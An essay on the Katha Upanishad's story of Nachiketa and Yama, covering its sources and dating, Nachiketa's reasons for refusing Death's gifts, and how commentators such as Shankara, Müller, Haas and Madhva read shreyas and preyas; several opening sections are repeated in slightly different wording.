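# Nachiketa and Yama: Refusing Death's Gifts for the Good over the Pleasant

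## What is the story of Nachiketa and Death, and where does it come from?

The Katha Upanishad is a Sanskrit text, about two thousand years old, in which a boy named Nachiketa questions Yama, the god of death. Yama has promised him three wishes, or boons. For the third, Nachiketa asks whether a person still exists after dying, and Yama offers him wealth, pleasure and a long life instead of an answer. When the boy refuses them all, Yama agrees to teach him and begins by contrasting *shreyas*, the good, with *preyas*, the pleasant. The episode bears on an old debate in ethics about hedonism, the view that pleasure is the only thing good in itself for a person and pain the only thing bad in itself. Nachiketa seems to act on the opposite view, though how far his reasons support it is debatable.

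### The Upanishads and their ideas

The Upanishads are part of the Veda, the oldest body of Hindu scripture, which priests composed and handed down by word of mouth. According to Olivelle's *The Early Upanisads* (1998), each priestly school had a collection of verses or formulas for the sacrifice and a prose work, called a Brahmana, that explained the rites. Members kept adding speculation about what the rites secretly meant, and some of these additions came to be called Upanishads. The two oldest probably date from the seventh or sixth century BCE, and people may still have been composing new ones in the sixteenth century CE. Olivelle thinks it is futile to look for a single philosophy in all of them.

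Some ideas do recur. *Atman* is the self, which in the Katha Upanishad does not die with the body. Haas (2024), in the *Kommentar* (commentary) to a German translation of the text, traces the word's meaning from a kind of life force to the body or trunk, and only late in the Vedic period to a conscious soul. *Brahman* is ultimate reality, which some schools identify with the atman. The similar word "Brahmin" refers to a member of the priestly class. Ritual specialists promised the sacrificer a place in heaven, but they worried that his merit might run out and he would die again there, which they called "re-death". Belief in rebirth on earth grew alongside this idea, and with it the hope of *moksha*, liberation from the cycle of death and rebirth. These beliefs coexisted, and the people who put the Katha Upanishad together knew several of them.

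### The story

Haas numbers the text's six sections consecutively, so his verse 2.1 is 1.2.1 in other editions. The story fills the first section.

Nachiketa's father, Vajashravasa, gives away everything he owns. Haas takes this to be the end of a sacrifice, most likely the Vishvajit, for which one ritual handbook sets the priests' fee at a thousand cows and a hundred horses, or the sacrificer's entire property. A rite of this kind took effect only once the priests had their fee. As the cows go by, "faith" (*shraddha*) comes over the boy, and he notices their condition. In Haas's translation, *Text und Übersetzung*, they have drunk their water and eaten their grass, their milk is gone and they have no strength left. The boy thinks that whoever gives such animals goes to joyless worlds (1.3). So he asks his father three times, "To whom will you give me?" His father answers, "To Death I give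 you" (1.4).

The text doesn't explain why Nachiketa asks his question, so Müller adds a reason in brackets in *The Upanishads, Part 2*. The father had promised all he possessed, and his son was among his possessions. Other scholars have seen Nachiketa as a young critic of sacrifice itself. Haas rejects that reading, I think rightly, since the boy soon uses one of his boons to learn a sacrifice.

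## What is the story of Nachiketa and Death, and where does it come from?

The Katha Upanishad is a Sanskrit text, about two thousand years old, in which a boy named Nachiketa questions Yama, the god of death. Yama has promised the boy three boons, or wishes. For the third, Nachiketa asks whether a person still exists after dying, and Yama offers him wealth, pleasure and a long life to drop the question. The boy refuses them all. Yama relents and begins his teaching by contrasting *shreyas*, the good, with *preyas*, the pleasant. The story bears on the old ethical question of whether anything besides pleasure is worth having for its own sake. Hedonists hold that pleasure is the only thing good in itself for a person, and pain the only thing bad in itself. Nachiketa seems to act on the opposite view, though it is debatable how far his reasons support it.

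### The Upanishads and their ideas

The Upanishads are part of the Veda, the oldest body of Hindu scripture, which priests composed and passed down orally. According to Olivelle's *The Early Upanisads* (1998), each priestly school had a collection of verses or formulas for the sacrifice and a prose work, called a Brahmana, that explained the rites. Members of the schools kept adding speculation about the rites' secret meaning, and some of these additions came to be called Upanishads. The two oldest probably date from the seventh or sixth century BCE, and people may still have been composing new ones in the sixteenth century CE. Olivelle thinks it futile to look for a single philosophy in all of them.

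Some ideas do recur. *Atman* is the self, which in the Katha Upanishad does not die with the body. Haas (2024), in the *Kommentar* (commentary) to a German translation of the text, traces the word's meaning from a kind of life force to the body or trunk, and only late in the Vedic period to a conscious soul. *Brahman* is ultimate reality, which some schools identify with the atman. (A Brahmin is a member of the priestly class.) Ritual specialists promised the sacrificer a place in heaven after death, but they worried that his stored-up merit might run out and he would die again there. They called this "re-death". Alongside this idea grew the belief in rebirth on earth, and with it the hope of *moksha*, liberation from the cycle of death and rebirth. These beliefs coexisted, and the people who compiled the Katha Upanishad knew several of them.

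### The story

Haas numbers the text's six sections consecutively, so his verse 2.1 is 1.2.1 in other editions. The story fills the first section.

Nachiketa's father, Vajashravasa, gives away everything he owns. Haas takes this to be the end of a sacrifice, most likely the Vishvajit. One ritual handbook sets the priests' fee for the Vishvajit at a thousand cows and a hundred horses, or else the sacrificer's entire property. Such a rite took effect only once the priests had their fee. As the cows go by, "faith" (*shraddha*) comes over the boy. In Haas's translation, *Text und Übersetzung*, the cows have drunk their water and eaten their grass, their milk is gone and they have no strength left. The boy thinks that whoever gives such animals goes to joyless worlds (1.3), so he asks his father, "To whom will you give me?" He asks a second and a third time, and his father says, "To Death I give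 you" (1.4).

Müller, in *The Upanishads, Part 2*, adds a bracketed explanation of why Nachiketa asks his question, which is that his father had promised to give away all he possessed, including his son. Other scholars have seen the boy as a young critic of sacrifice itself. Haas rejects that reading, with good reason. In other texts *shraddha* means trust that the ritual works, the boy's complaint about the cows is that they are a defective fee, and he soon uses a boon to learn a sacrifice. The father's anger in verse 1.4 is an inference, since the verse gives only his words. The text mentions the anger later, when the boy asks for it to end.

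Nachiketa sets off for Yama's house. Many have died before him and many will follow; in one verse, a mortal ripens like grain and like grain is born again (1.6). Yama is out, and the boy spends three nights there without food. This is serious for a host, because a Brahmin guest who goes unfed takes with him the householder's hopes, the merit of his sacrifices, his sons and his cattle (1.8). So when Yama comes home, he greets the boy with respect and offers him three boons to make up for the three nights (1.9).

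With his first wish, Nachiketa asks that his father be calm, well disposed and no longer angry, and greet him gladly once Yama has let him go (1.10). Yama agrees. The wish is sly because nobody has yet said that the boy may leave, and by asking for a welcome he also secures his release. Haas compares him to Savitri, a princess in the epic *Mahabharata*, who gets Yama to promise her a hundred sons and then points out that she needs her dead husband back to have them.

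For his second boon, Nachiketa asks Yama to teach him the fire that leads to heaven, where he says there is no fear, old age, hunger or thirst, and no Yama (1.12–13). "Fire" here means a brick altar and the ritual of building it. Yama explains which bricks to use, how many, and how to lay them, and the boy repeats the lesson as he heard it. Delighted, Yama names the fire after him and also gives him a *srinka*. Müller interpreted this rare word as a chain. Haas, following the Indologist Henk Bodewitz, interprets it as a gold disc that the builders buried under the altar.

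The Nachiketa fire was a real ritual, one of five variants of the Agnicayana. The Agnicayana was the most expensive of the great Vedic sacrifices. It lasted a year and ended with a bird-shaped altar of several hundred bricks. The priests built it to give the sacrificer a new, immortal body for the next life. Yama adds that this fire lies hidden in the cavity of the heart (1.14), where the self is normally located. Haas therefore reads the second boon as already leading towards the teaching that follows the third, although commentators disagree about what sort of heaven the second boon wins.

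For his third boon, Nachiketa asks Yama to teach him whether a man still exists after death, since some say he does and others say he does not (1.20). Yama replies that even the gods once had doubts about this, begs to be excused from answering, and offers worldly goods instead. The boy refuses them as short-lived and unsatisfying. Yama then praises him for preferring the good to the pleasant and teaches him about the atman, which neither comes into being nor dies.

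The question is odd at this point, because Nachiketa has just learned how to reach a heaven whose inhabitants are immortal, and now he wonders whether the dead exist at all. The nineteenth-century Sanskritist William Dwight Whitney, whom Haas quotes in the *Kohärenzanalyse*, a study of the text's coherence, found this "little less than absurd". Bodewitz suggested that the boy is asking what kind of survival awaits the dead, an eternal life of one's own or absorption into something higher. Haas observes that people can be promised immortality through a rite without anyone having said what it is in a person that survives, and that Vedic texts mostly leave this open. The deniers in the verse may also be real opponents. Ramkrishna Bhattacharya thinks of materialists, who denied any afterlife, while Haas thinks Buddhists are more likely, since Brahmins took them to deny a lasting self. That identification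 is a guess, and Haas allows that the question makes sense without it, but it fits the answer, which concerns the self far more than the next world.

### Older and later versions

An older telling survives in the Taittiriya Brahmana (3.11.8), and the prose at the start of the Upanishad repeats it almost word for word. The two then diverge. In the Brahmana, nothing is wrong with the cows. After giving his son to Death, the father tells the boy to go while Death is away, stay three nights, and eat nothing. When Death asks what he ate on the first night, the boy is to say "your offspring", for the second "your cattle", and for the third "your good works". In Müller's translation, included in IntraText's *Upanishads*, a mysterious voice gives these instructions, while Haas assigns them to the father. The boy does as he is told, and Death, alarmed, grants him three boons.

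The three wishes are simpler than those in the Upanishad. First, the boy asks to return to his father alive. Second, he asks how to make the merit of his sacrifices and good works last, and Death teaches him the Nachiketa fire. Third, he asks how to ward off re-death, and Death teaches him the Nachiketa fire again, which ends the conversation. Death grants the third wish without hesitating or offering anything in its place, so the boy has nothing to refuse.

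So the Upanishad adds both the temptation and the doubt that provokes it. It also uses the tale for a different purpose. In the Brahmana, the story explains how a ritual got its name and supports the claim that it works, since Death himself had to give away the means of escaping him. In the Upanishad, it introduces a doctrine of the self; Müller called the old story "a peg on which to hang the doctrines of the Upanishad". The boy is also a little more grown-up. He comes up with his own wishes instead of reciting lines his father gave him, and he argues.

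Paul Deussen, a German philosopher and translator of the Upanishads, believed that the borrowing went the other way. He argued that three wishes should rise in importance, and that no storyteller would answer the third by repeating the answer to the second. The original must therefore have answered the third wish with a teaching about eternal liberation, which some priest cut out and clumsily replaced with the ritual. Haas traces this view to Deussen's conviction that the thinkers of the Upanishads had set out to overcome ritual religion. The theory also requires a lost original, of which there is no trace. A more ordinary explanation is enough. Storytellers like things in threes, and Bodewitz pointed out that lasting merit and escape from re-death are effectively the same in the Brahmanas.

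The *Mahabharata* (13.70) later retells the story to encourage the giving of cows. Ganguly, in *Mahabharata Anusasana Parva*, translates the opening, in which the elder Bhishma tells it to King Yudhishthira, who wants to hear more about the merit of such gifts. The boy falls into a deathlike state, sees the heavenly worlds, and learns from Yama that people reach them by giving cattle. For people without cattle, in the translation on Krishnakosh's *Mahabharata Anushasna Parva Chapter 71:4*, Yama recommends giving a cow made of ghee, which will earn the giver rivers of ghee. Sesame or water can be used instead of ghee to make the cow.

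In 1968 the scholar H. D. Velankar claimed to have found the story's origin in the Rig Veda, the oldest of the Vedic collections. Hymn 10.135 has a boy, a father and Yama's realm, but there it is apparently the father who has died. In the *Einleitung*, the introduction to the same German book, Haas finds the likeness too vague to show that the story descends from the hymn.

### When the text took shape

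Estimates of the Upanishad's age vary by centuries. A. L. Basham and Richard King put it at roughly the fifth century BCE. Olivelle prefers the last few centuries BCE, and warns that any attempt to date an Upanishad more closely than that is "as stable as a house of cards". Haas thinks the text has no single date, because people compiled it gradually between about 300 BCE and 200 CE from materials of very different ages.

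The argument for such a late start rests partly on one word. In 1.21, where Yama tries to put the boy off, he calls the matter a subtle *dharma*, meaning a teaching. Haas argues that the Buddha or his followers gave the word that sense and that Brahmin authors adopted it from them. The verse probably belongs to the oldest material in the Upanishad, so even that material should be later than the Buddha, whose lifetime Haas places in the fifth century BCE. The text also shares whole verses with two other Upanishads and the *Bhagavad Gita*, which scholars date to between the second century BCE and the second century CE or later. The end of the period is based on a famous comparison of the body to a chariot (3.3–9), which has parallels in parts of the *Mahabharata* that, on one theory of the epic's growth, editors added between 50 and 150 CE. The end date is less certain than the start, because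 parallels don't show who copied whom, and Haas thinks many such verses circulated by themselves before anyone fixed them in a text. We can be certain only that the work was begun after the Buddha and was complete by around the eighth century CE, when the philosopher Shankara wrote a commentary on it.

Earlier scholars often reasoned that a text containing ancient verses must be ancient. Haas compares this to dating a stone tool by the age of the stone. A compiler can put an old verse into a new work, as the compiler of the Katha Upanishad did with the Brahmana passage at its beginning. Old-fashioned grammar is also weak evidence of age, since a poet could imitate it to sound Vedic.

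All this affects how much readers can infer from the temptation scene. Friedrich Weller, in a 1953 book on the text, thought that the third boon had originally consisted of three verses: the question, Yama's first reply and the boy's final insistence (1.20, 1.21 and 1.29). He considered the offers and the refusal later padding, because haggling seemed to him beneath both characters. That is a judgement of taste, and Haas treats Weller's method as obsolete. In Haas's analysis, 1.9 to 2.13 is a single unit of 34 verses in one metre, most of them written specially for this Upanishad, perhaps by one author or a small circle who knew each other. The unit includes the offers, the refusal and the verses on the good and the pleasant. If Haas is right, the same person or group probably wrote both the boy's reasons and Yama's comment on them, so readers may fairly use one to interpret the other.

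## What does Death offer, and are Nachiketa's reasons for refusing it good ones?

The bargaining over the third boon takes up nine verses (1.21–1.29). Yama first tries to excuse himself by saying that even the gods had doubts about the question. Nachiketa takes this as a reason to persist, because he is unlikely to find another teacher as good as Death and no other wish compares with this one (1.22). Yama begins to offer him things only after this reply.

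### The offers

Yama first offers Nachiketa sons and grandsons who will live to be a hundred, plenty of cattle, elephants, gold and horses, a large tract of land, and as many years of life as he likes (1.23). Next he tells him to name any other wish he thinks equal to an answer about death, offers wealth and long life again, and promises to fulfill all his desires (1.24). Finally he lets him ask for whatever is hardest to get in the world of mortals, and shows him women with chariots and musical instruments who will wait on him. In return, Nachiketa must stop asking about death (1.25). In the Sanskrit they are "these" women, as if they were in the room, and Haas wonders in *Text und Übersetzung* whether Yama has conjured them up.

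Yama presents everything on his list as something to desire and enjoy, though sons and land are not pleasures in the way that music is. Nachiketa treats the list the same way in his answer.

Shankara's commentary, which Sastri (1928) translated in *Katha Upanishad with Shankara's Commentary* and a blog reposted as *Katha Upanishad* (2022), explains some of Yama's thinking. Yama also offers long life because the other gifts would be useless to someone who died young, and he means a life in which the body stays vigorous. He considers the boy's question about as useful as counting a crow's teeth.

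### Is Yama testing him?

According to Shankara, Death speaks as he does in 1.21 "in order to test" (in Sastri's translation) whether Nachiketa is fit for knowledge of the atman. In Shankara's comment on 2.1, Death begins to teach once Nachiketa has passed. On his view, only people who are disgusted with the passing rewards of ritual are entitled to this knowledge, so Death has to find out whether Nachiketa is one of them.

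However, none of the nine verses mentions a test, and Yama's "release me" sounds like a plea. In *A Dialogue of Life and Death*, a comparison of the Upanishad with Plato's *Phaedo*, Tubaly (2022) describes Yama as reluctant at first and thinks the force of the boy's demand makes him share what he knows. Haas likewise writes in the *Kommentar* that Yama has given up his resistance by the start of the second section. Even Shankara's comparison fits reluctance better than a test, because he has Yama beg the boy not to press him as a creditor presses a debtor, which implies an obligation that an examiner would not have.

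Radhakrishnan and Krishnaraj, in *Kaṭha Upaniṣad*, describe Yama both as reluctant to answer and as testing Nachiketa. They compare the scene with Mara's temptation of the Buddha, and note that Mara is simply an evil tempter, whereas Yama reveals the truth himself "when once his reluctance is overcome". A few pages later they have him teaching "after testing Naciketas". These descriptions can both be true if Yama didn't want to answer and learned from the refusal that the boy was worth answering. His later praise (2.3–2.4) shows only that the refusal impressed him, which it would have done whether or not he had planned a test.

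What Nachiketa is turning down depends on whether Yama is testing him or is reluctant to answer. In a test, the gifts may never have been available, and a boy who reached for them would simply have failed. If Yama is reluctant, he is really offering them in exchange for dropping the question, and the size of the offer is some evidence that the answer is worth having. It could also mean that the answer is terrible, but Yama has called it "subtle", which would be an odd word for a plain "no".

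### The reasons for refusing

Nachiketa's first reason is that the pleasures do not last (1.26). His word for them, *shvobhava*, means roughly "there until tomorrow"; Shankara takes it to mean that nobody can be sure they will exist the next day. Nachiketa adds that even a whole life is short. He needs this second point because Yama has offered him as many years as he likes, and with enough years he could replace each pleasure as it faded. Shankara counts even the life of Brahma, the creator god, as short.

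Nachiketa's argument assumes that a good that ends is worth less than one that lasts. If so, he has a reason to prefer a lasting good if he can get one. But he hasn't shown that a short-lived pleasure, such as a good dinner, is worth nothing, or that he should turn it down when nothing better is available.

Nachiketa also says that these pleasures wear out the senses. A hedonist could agree that enjoyment uses up the power to enjoy, and would then have good reason to look after his eyes and ears. The argument therefore supports moderation or gentler pleasures, but leaves open whether the boy should refuse them all. Shankara strengthens it by adding that the women and other enjoyments also destroy virtue, intellect and fame, which Nachiketa doesn't mention. But Shankara also weakens it, because on his reading Yama was offering a body that would not wear out.

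Paul Deussen found a different argument in the same line. In his German version, which ashtangayoga.info reproduces, worry about tomorrow makes the strength of the senses wither. That would affect even a rich man who never overindulged.

Nachiketa's next reason is that wealth cannot satisfy a man (1.27). The English verse in the online *Katha Upanishad* has "happy" where Haas has "satisfied". Haas's version is easier to believe, because plenty of people enjoy their money and still want more. Shankara supports the claim from experience, saying that nobody has found that getting wealth guarantees delight. If that is right, wealth is not enough for a contented life. It may still be useful, though, and Nachiketa never says that other gifts, such as children and music, fail to satisfy.

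The rest of 1.27 is harder to interpret, because Sanskrit has no question marks and translators disagree about which clauses are questions. Nachiketa speaks of getting wealth now that he has seen Death, and then of living for as long as Death rules. Readers have drawn at least three different arguments from these lines.

Shankara reads both as statements. On his reading, anyone who has met Yama will get wealth if he wants it and will live as long as Yama is in office, so Nachiketa would waste a wish by asking for either. Radhakrishnan and Krishnaraj turn both into questions, the first being "Shall we enjoy wealth when we have seen thee?", and explain that the fear of death takes away the zest for living. Haas makes only the first a question, and in *Text und Übersetzung* the boy asks whether he should acquire possessions after seeing Death, then says he will live for as long as Death decides.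 Olivelle, whom Haas quotes in a note, has "Will we get to keep wealth", which makes the concern losing wealth.

Shankara's version is the best argument if its premise is true, since it makes sense to spend a rare wish on something you can't get otherwise. But it is strange to suppose that meeting Death would make anyone rich. On the other readings, the premise is that a good which depends on someone else's permission is insecure, and that this spoils it. It follows that no amount of property will free Nachiketa from death, but not that property is worthless until he dies. Many people who know they are mortal enjoy themselves a good deal. Yama has also just promised him as many years as he likes, so Nachiketa could worry about an early death only if he doubted that promise.

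His last reason is that no ageing mortal who has met the undying would delight in a very long life (1.28). Haas calls part of the translation uncertain. One rare word may mean "standing here below", and Shankara knew another reading of it, in which the boy asks when a person who seeks higher things would ever crave sons and wealth. The disagreement about the opening words is more important. In Olivelle's translation the person "has met those that do not die or grow old", while in Haas's he has attained the agelessness of the immortals himself.

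If Nachiketa has attained immortality, extra years are no use to him. If he has only met the immortals, his argument is that people who have seen something much better stop enjoying what they had. This is often true, and it would explain why he wouldn't enjoy the gifts, which is a good reason for him to refuse them. But people who have never met an immortal could still delight in a long life, and he gives no reason to think they would be making a mistake.

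### Choosing before he knows the answer

Nachiketa refuses the gifts without knowing what Yama will tell him. Shankara brings out the risk by having Yama suggest another boon "whose fruit is certain". Nachiketa is giving up elephants to learn whether a person still exists after death, and the answer might be no. In that case he would have thrown away the best possible version of the only life he will ever have.

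Nachiketa's own arguments help less here than they seem to. The complaint that pleasures are short is strongest when there is something longer to compare them with, and the argument from the undying assumes that there is. If nobody survives death, both arguments lose much of their force. The arguments that pleasures wear out the senses and that wealth doesn't satisfy would still hold, but they recommend moderation.

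It helps to set the choice out as a bet, although nobody in the story does so. Let *G* be what the gifts would add to the ordinary life he will otherwise go home to. Let *L* be the value of a lasting good that he can reach only by way of Yama's answer, and *p* the probability that there is one. If there isn't, he still learns the truth, and *K* is what that is worth to him. Refusing is the better bet when

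*pL* + (1 − *p*)*K* > *G*.

So he can reasonably refuse even if he thinks the answer will probably be no, provided that *L* is large enough. If *L* is infinite, any chance at all is enough. This is the reasoning of Pascal's wager, the seventeenth-century argument for betting on God, and it has the same weakness. It would also require the boy to give up everything for any stranger who hinted at an endless reward, so he needs some reason to take this particular chance seriously.

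Nachiketa has several reasons to believe that people survive death. He is talking to Death in Death's own house, and Death has already taught him a ritual that leads to heaven. Radhakrishnan and Krishnaraj conclude that he has no doubt about survival, because he has already said that mortals are born again like grain (1.6). They think he wants to know what becomes of a person who has achieved liberation. Haas is not sure that Nachiketa speaks verse 1.6, which could belong to the narrator, but the other reasons don't depend on it.

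This reading rules out simple extinction as the answer, but the answer could perhaps still be unwelcome. Radhakrishnan and Krishnaraj compare a passage in another Upanishad, where the sage Yajnavalkya tells his wife Maitreyi that the liberated have no separate consciousness and dissolve like a lump of salt in water. She is bewildered, and Nachiketa, who has just turned down a kingdom, might be too.

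*L* also has to depend on knowing the answer. If everyone survives death in the same way whether or not they know about it, Nachiketa could take the gifts now and find out later. Shankara sees this and says that reaching the highest goal depends on clear knowledge of the atman. Without such a link, the case for refusing has to rest on *K*, the value of knowing for its own sake. The boy's words support this a little. Here he asks only to know, whereas in the older version of the story he asks how to ward off a second death. He also never asks Yama here to make the answer a happy one.

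### The materialist's reply

Yama says that the man who thinks this is the only world is childish and dazzled by wealth, and "falls again and again into my power" (2.6, in Radhakrishnan and Krishnaraj's version). Bhattacharya relies partly on this verse to argue that the Upanishad is aimed at materialists. Haas objects in the *Kommentar* that in nearly all the parallels Bhattacharya cites, the unbelievers deny this world as well as the next. Whoever Yama has in mind, the threat of dying repeatedly would not trouble a materialist, who does not believe in rebirth.

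The best-known Indian materialists are the Charvakas. Almost none of their own writing survives, and the usual source for their views on pleasure is the *Sarvadarshanasamgraha*, a survey of philosophical schools by Madhava, a fourteenth-century Vedantin who disagreed with them. In his account, they hold that pleasure is the goal of life and that people shouldn't reject it because it comes mixed with pain. They argue that nobody throws away good rice because it has a husk, and that people who want fish take them with the scales and bones. They conclude that it is sensible to enjoy the pleasure and avoid as much of the pain as possible.

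This reply addresses a general complaint about pleasure, and it fits some of Nachiketa's arguments better than others. It works best against the claim that pleasures wear out the senses, because a pleasure is still worth having if the enjoyment outweighs the damage. But a ruined palate doesn't recover, whereas removing a husk leaves the grain whole, so a careful Charvaka would have to ration himself. The reply also works fairly well against the complaint about wealth, since a man is right to eat rice today even though he will be hungry tomorrow. It would fail there only if getting rich made him want so much more that he ended up worse off.

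The objection that the pleasures are brief needs a separate answer, because a short pleasure need not be mixed with pain. The Charvaka has to add that no longer-lasting good exists. If so, he wins the point easily. He can also agree with Nachiketa that everyone lives at Death's mercy and conclude that people had better enjoy themselves soon. But he has no answer to Shankara's version of 1.27, where the reason for refusing the gifts is that the boy will get them anyway, not that they are bad.

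The Charvaka's rice and fish don't answer the argument from the undying. His only reply is to deny that anyone has met an immortal. This is false within the story, since Nachiketa is talking to one, but it is much more plausible to a reader outside it. Yama gives no proof against it, and later says that reasoning cannot reach this knowledge (2.9). The dispute therefore returns to Nachiketa's original question of whether a person still exists after death.

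### The srinka

Nachiketa seems to accept one valuable thing. After the second boon Yama tells him to take a glittering *srinka* (1.16), but in 2.3 Yama praises him for not taking a *srinka* "made of wealth", in which many people sink. The two verses appear to contradict each other, and nobody is certain what the word means.

Shankara gives two meanings for the gift in 1.16, a necklace of precious stones or the path of ritual action, which bears many fruits. Radhakrishnan and Krishnaraj read it as a chain in 1.16 but as a road to wealth in 2.3, where people sink in it, because people don't sink in a chain. If it is a chain in both verses, they suggest changing one letter of the Sanskrit so that people get entangled in it instead. In his notes on ashtangayoga.info, Müller suspected that 1.16–1.18 were added later and that the chain got into 1.16 because someone misunderstood 2.3. Haas replies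 in the *Kommentar* that the mention in 2.3 makes no sense without the gift in 1.16.

The gold disc that Bodewitz proposed removes most of the difficulty. The sacrificer wears such a disc round his neck, which would also explain why later readers thought of a necklace. The priests then bury it, and it is supposed to stay buried. Nachiketa takes the disc only for use in the rite, so Yama can both give it to him and praise him for not taking it as wealth. Bodewitz also keeps the idea of sinking, which he pictures as people stuck in a bog.

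If this is right, Nachiketa does not object to gold as such, and his refusal is less severe than it looks. But this depends on how one reads one line. Haas translates 2.3 as saying that the boy did not take the srinka "as an object of possession", and the only support for that "as" in the Sanskrit is an adjective, "made of wealth".

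## What do shreyas and preyas mean, and how have commentators read them?

After the refusal, Yama starts his teaching with two verses that apply to everyone (2.1–2.2). He says that the good and the pleasant are different, that they have different aims, and that both bind a person. Things go well for whoever takes the good, but whoever chooses the pleasant misses the aim. Both come to a person, and the wise man examines them, tells them apart and prefers the good, while the fool chooses the pleasant. Translators and commentators disagree about what the "aim" is, how the good can "bind" anyone, and why the fool chooses as he does.

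### The wording of the two verses

Both nouns are comparatives. *Preyas* comes from *priya*, "dear", and means "dearer". *Shreyas* means "better", but it was also an ordinary noun for a person's welfare, so it would be risky to infer from the grammar that Yama is ranking the two on a single scale. In 2.3 he uses the plain adjective *priya* when he says that Nachiketa has dismissed pleasures "that are or seem delightful" (Müller's translation, in the online *Katha Upanishad*). So Yama allows that some of what Nachiketa turned down really was pleasant.

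The word *artha*, "aim", appears twice in 2.1. The good and the pleasant have different *arthas*, and whoever chooses the pleasant falls short of "*artha*". The verse doesn't specify whose *artha* this is, so translators have to decide. Müller has "misses his end", while Sastri has "forfeits the true end". In Müller's version, the man fails by his own standard, because pleasure did not get him what he wanted. In Sastri's, he may get everything he wanted and still fail by a standard he may never have accepted. Sastri's version fits the first half of the verse better. If the pleasant has its own aim, a man who pursues enjoyment can presumably reach it. But Sastri added the word "true", which matches Shankara's comment that the man misses "the true and eternal end of man".

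Translators also differ about what the good brings. The Sanskrit has only *sadhu*, "well", and both Müller and Haas keep to that. Sastri writes that "happiness comes to him", and Vasu (1909), in *Kathopanishad (Madhva commentary)*, has "there is freedom". Someone who read only Sastri's version might conclude that the good is worth choosing for the happiness it brings, but Yama doesn't say that here.

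In 2.2 the wise man literally walks round shreyas and preyas and separates them. The verb for his choice is the one Yama used when he told Nachiketa to choose a boon. Yama thus puts everyone in roughly Nachiketa's position, having to choose between two things.

### What the fool gets wrong

In the last line of 2.2, the fool chooses the pleasant *yogakshemad*. *Yogakshema* combines a word for getting things with a word for keeping them safe, and it can mean security or welfare in general. The ending is an ablative, which in Sanskrit can mean "rather than" or "because of".

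Haas takes the ending of *yogakshema* as "rather than". In *Text und Übersetzung*, the fool chooses the pleasant over *Heil*, a German word for both well-being and salvation. Haas numbers recurring things in the text and gives *yogakshema* the same number as *shreyas*, so he treats it as another name for the good. Müller takes the ending as "because of", and his fool chooses the pleasant "through greed and avarice". The two vices seem to match the two halves of the compound, greed for getting and avarice for keeping.

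The grammar favours Haas. In the line before, the wise man chooses the good over the pleasant, and "the pleasant" there is an ablative too. The small word *abhi* goes with it, but Ludwig Alsdorf, who studied the text's metre, wanted to delete *abhi* because it spoils the rhythm. Without it, the two lines have the same construction, and the fool reverses the wise man's choice.

Buddhists used *yogakshema*, in its Pali form, for the safety of nirvana, and Haas thinks that other terms in the Upanishad were taken from Buddhists. This weakens the objection that the word often concerns property and safety, and so would be an odd name for what Yama goes on to teach.

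The fool's mistake depends on the translation. In Haas's version he has two options and ranks them wrongly, whether from ignorance or weakness. Walter Slaje, another translator into German, whom Haas quotes in a note, uses *Nutzen*, "benefit", which makes the fool imprudent. In Müller's version the fault is in his character, and we don't learn what he passed over. Greed and avarice are also strange motives for a pleasure-seeker, since a miser goes without pleasures to keep his money. They suit the following verses better, where many people sink in wealth (2.3) and the delusion of wealth hides the next world from a careless man (2.6).

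The ending can also be read more literally as "because of". The fool would then choose the pleasant out of concern for getting and keeping things. That describes a careful man who provides for his family and locks his doors at night, so Yama would be criticising what most people call good sense.

### Shankara on knowledge and ignorance

Shankara belonged to the Advaita, or non-dualist, school, which identifies the atman with brahman. Tradition credits him with many works, and scholars, among them Ivan Andrijanić in 2020, have asked whether he wrote the commentary on this Upanishad. If he didn't, we should be wary of using his other books to fill its gaps, though its reading of these verses is clear enough without them.

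Shankara reads the good as having the nature of knowledge and the pleasant as having the nature of ignorance. Because they are opposed, the same person cannot pursue both and has to give one up. He probably has 2.4 in mind, where Yama says that ignorance and knowledge are far apart and lead in different directions. In the *Kommentar*, Haas treats these pairs as a series of opposites that Yama goes through to show what is wholesome and what is not, whereas Shankara makes them a single pair. Wanting the pleasant is then part of being mistaken about what one is, so the pleasant is no longer a lesser good that a sensible person might accept in moderation.

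I think this goes further than the two verses do. The wise man "prefers" the good to the pleasant, and someone can prefer one thing to another and still enjoy both when they don't conflict. Nachiketa's case doesn't show that they always conflict, since he had to choose only because of the bargain Yama offered him. Shankara can reply that Yama praises the boy for wanting knowledge and, in the same verse, for not letting his many desires tear him apart (2.4). That connects knowledge with the refusal, but it doesn't show that a person who already knew the atman would have to refuse a pleasure such as a good meal.

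Shankara also has to explain why Yama says that the good binds people, when it is supposed to free them. He takes "bind" here to mean having things to do. People who want prosperity must pursue the pleasant, and those who want immortality must pursue the good. In this sense, as Sastri translates it, "all men are said to be bound by these".

This is a mild sense for a verb that normally means to tie up, especially when the speaker is Death, who catches the souls of the dead in a noose. But the good and the pleasant are both subjects of the verb, so it needs a sense that fits both, as Shankara's does. His reading suits people who are still seeking the good better than those who have found it, who would have nothing left to do. Vasu's translation, in which both "draw down the man", is less convincing, because it is hard to see how the good would draw anyone down.

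At 2.2 Shankara anticipates an objection by asking why most people pursue the pleasant if they are free to pursue either. He answers that people of poor intelligence can't easily tell the two apart, either by how they are attained or by their results. In Sastri's translation, which the blog post *katha upanishad 1* (2022) reproduces, the two become "as it were mingled". On this reading, the fool pursues the pleasant because he has never properly separated it from the good, not because he weighed them and chose wrongly. This account is kinder to the fool than Müller's, and it explains why the wise man must first tell the two apart.

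### Had Nachiketa already accepted something pleasant?

Nachiketa asked for and received the fire ritual that leads to heaven before he refused any of Yama's gifts. If heaven is only pleasant, he had already chosen the pleasant once, and Yama's praise of him is too generous.

According to Vasu, Shankara held that knowledge of the heavenly fire was secondary and had nothing to do with liberation. The difficulty with this view is that heaven would then be a passing reward, and Nachiketa would have outgrown his desire for such things only between his second boon and his third. Paul Deussen also thought that the second boon brought temporary bliss, but admitted that Nachiketa's enthusiastic description of heaven doesn't really support this.

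Madhva, a medieval philosopher who took Vishnu to be the supreme God and distinct from individual souls, gave the second boon a much higher value. He quotes a text according to which someone who meditates on Vishnu in the fire and performs the Nachiketa sacrifice three times goes to heaven, lives there without fear for a vast cosmic age, and then attains immortality. Vasu calls this liberation by stages. On Madhva's reading, Nachiketa had accepted a slow route to the good with the second boon.

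Madhva argues that "Agni", the word for the fire and its god, is here a name of Vishnu. Yama says that this Agni leads to an endless world, which Madhva holds most naturally means liberation. He adds that, according to another Upanishad, a man who doesn't know the Imperishable wins only a world that ends, even if he sacrifices for thousands of years. He concludes that the fire must stand for the God whom the sacrificer knows through it. The argument has some force against anyone who thinks that the boy's heaven is temporary. But Yama's lesson also covers bricks (1.15), which Madhva has to interpret as deities.

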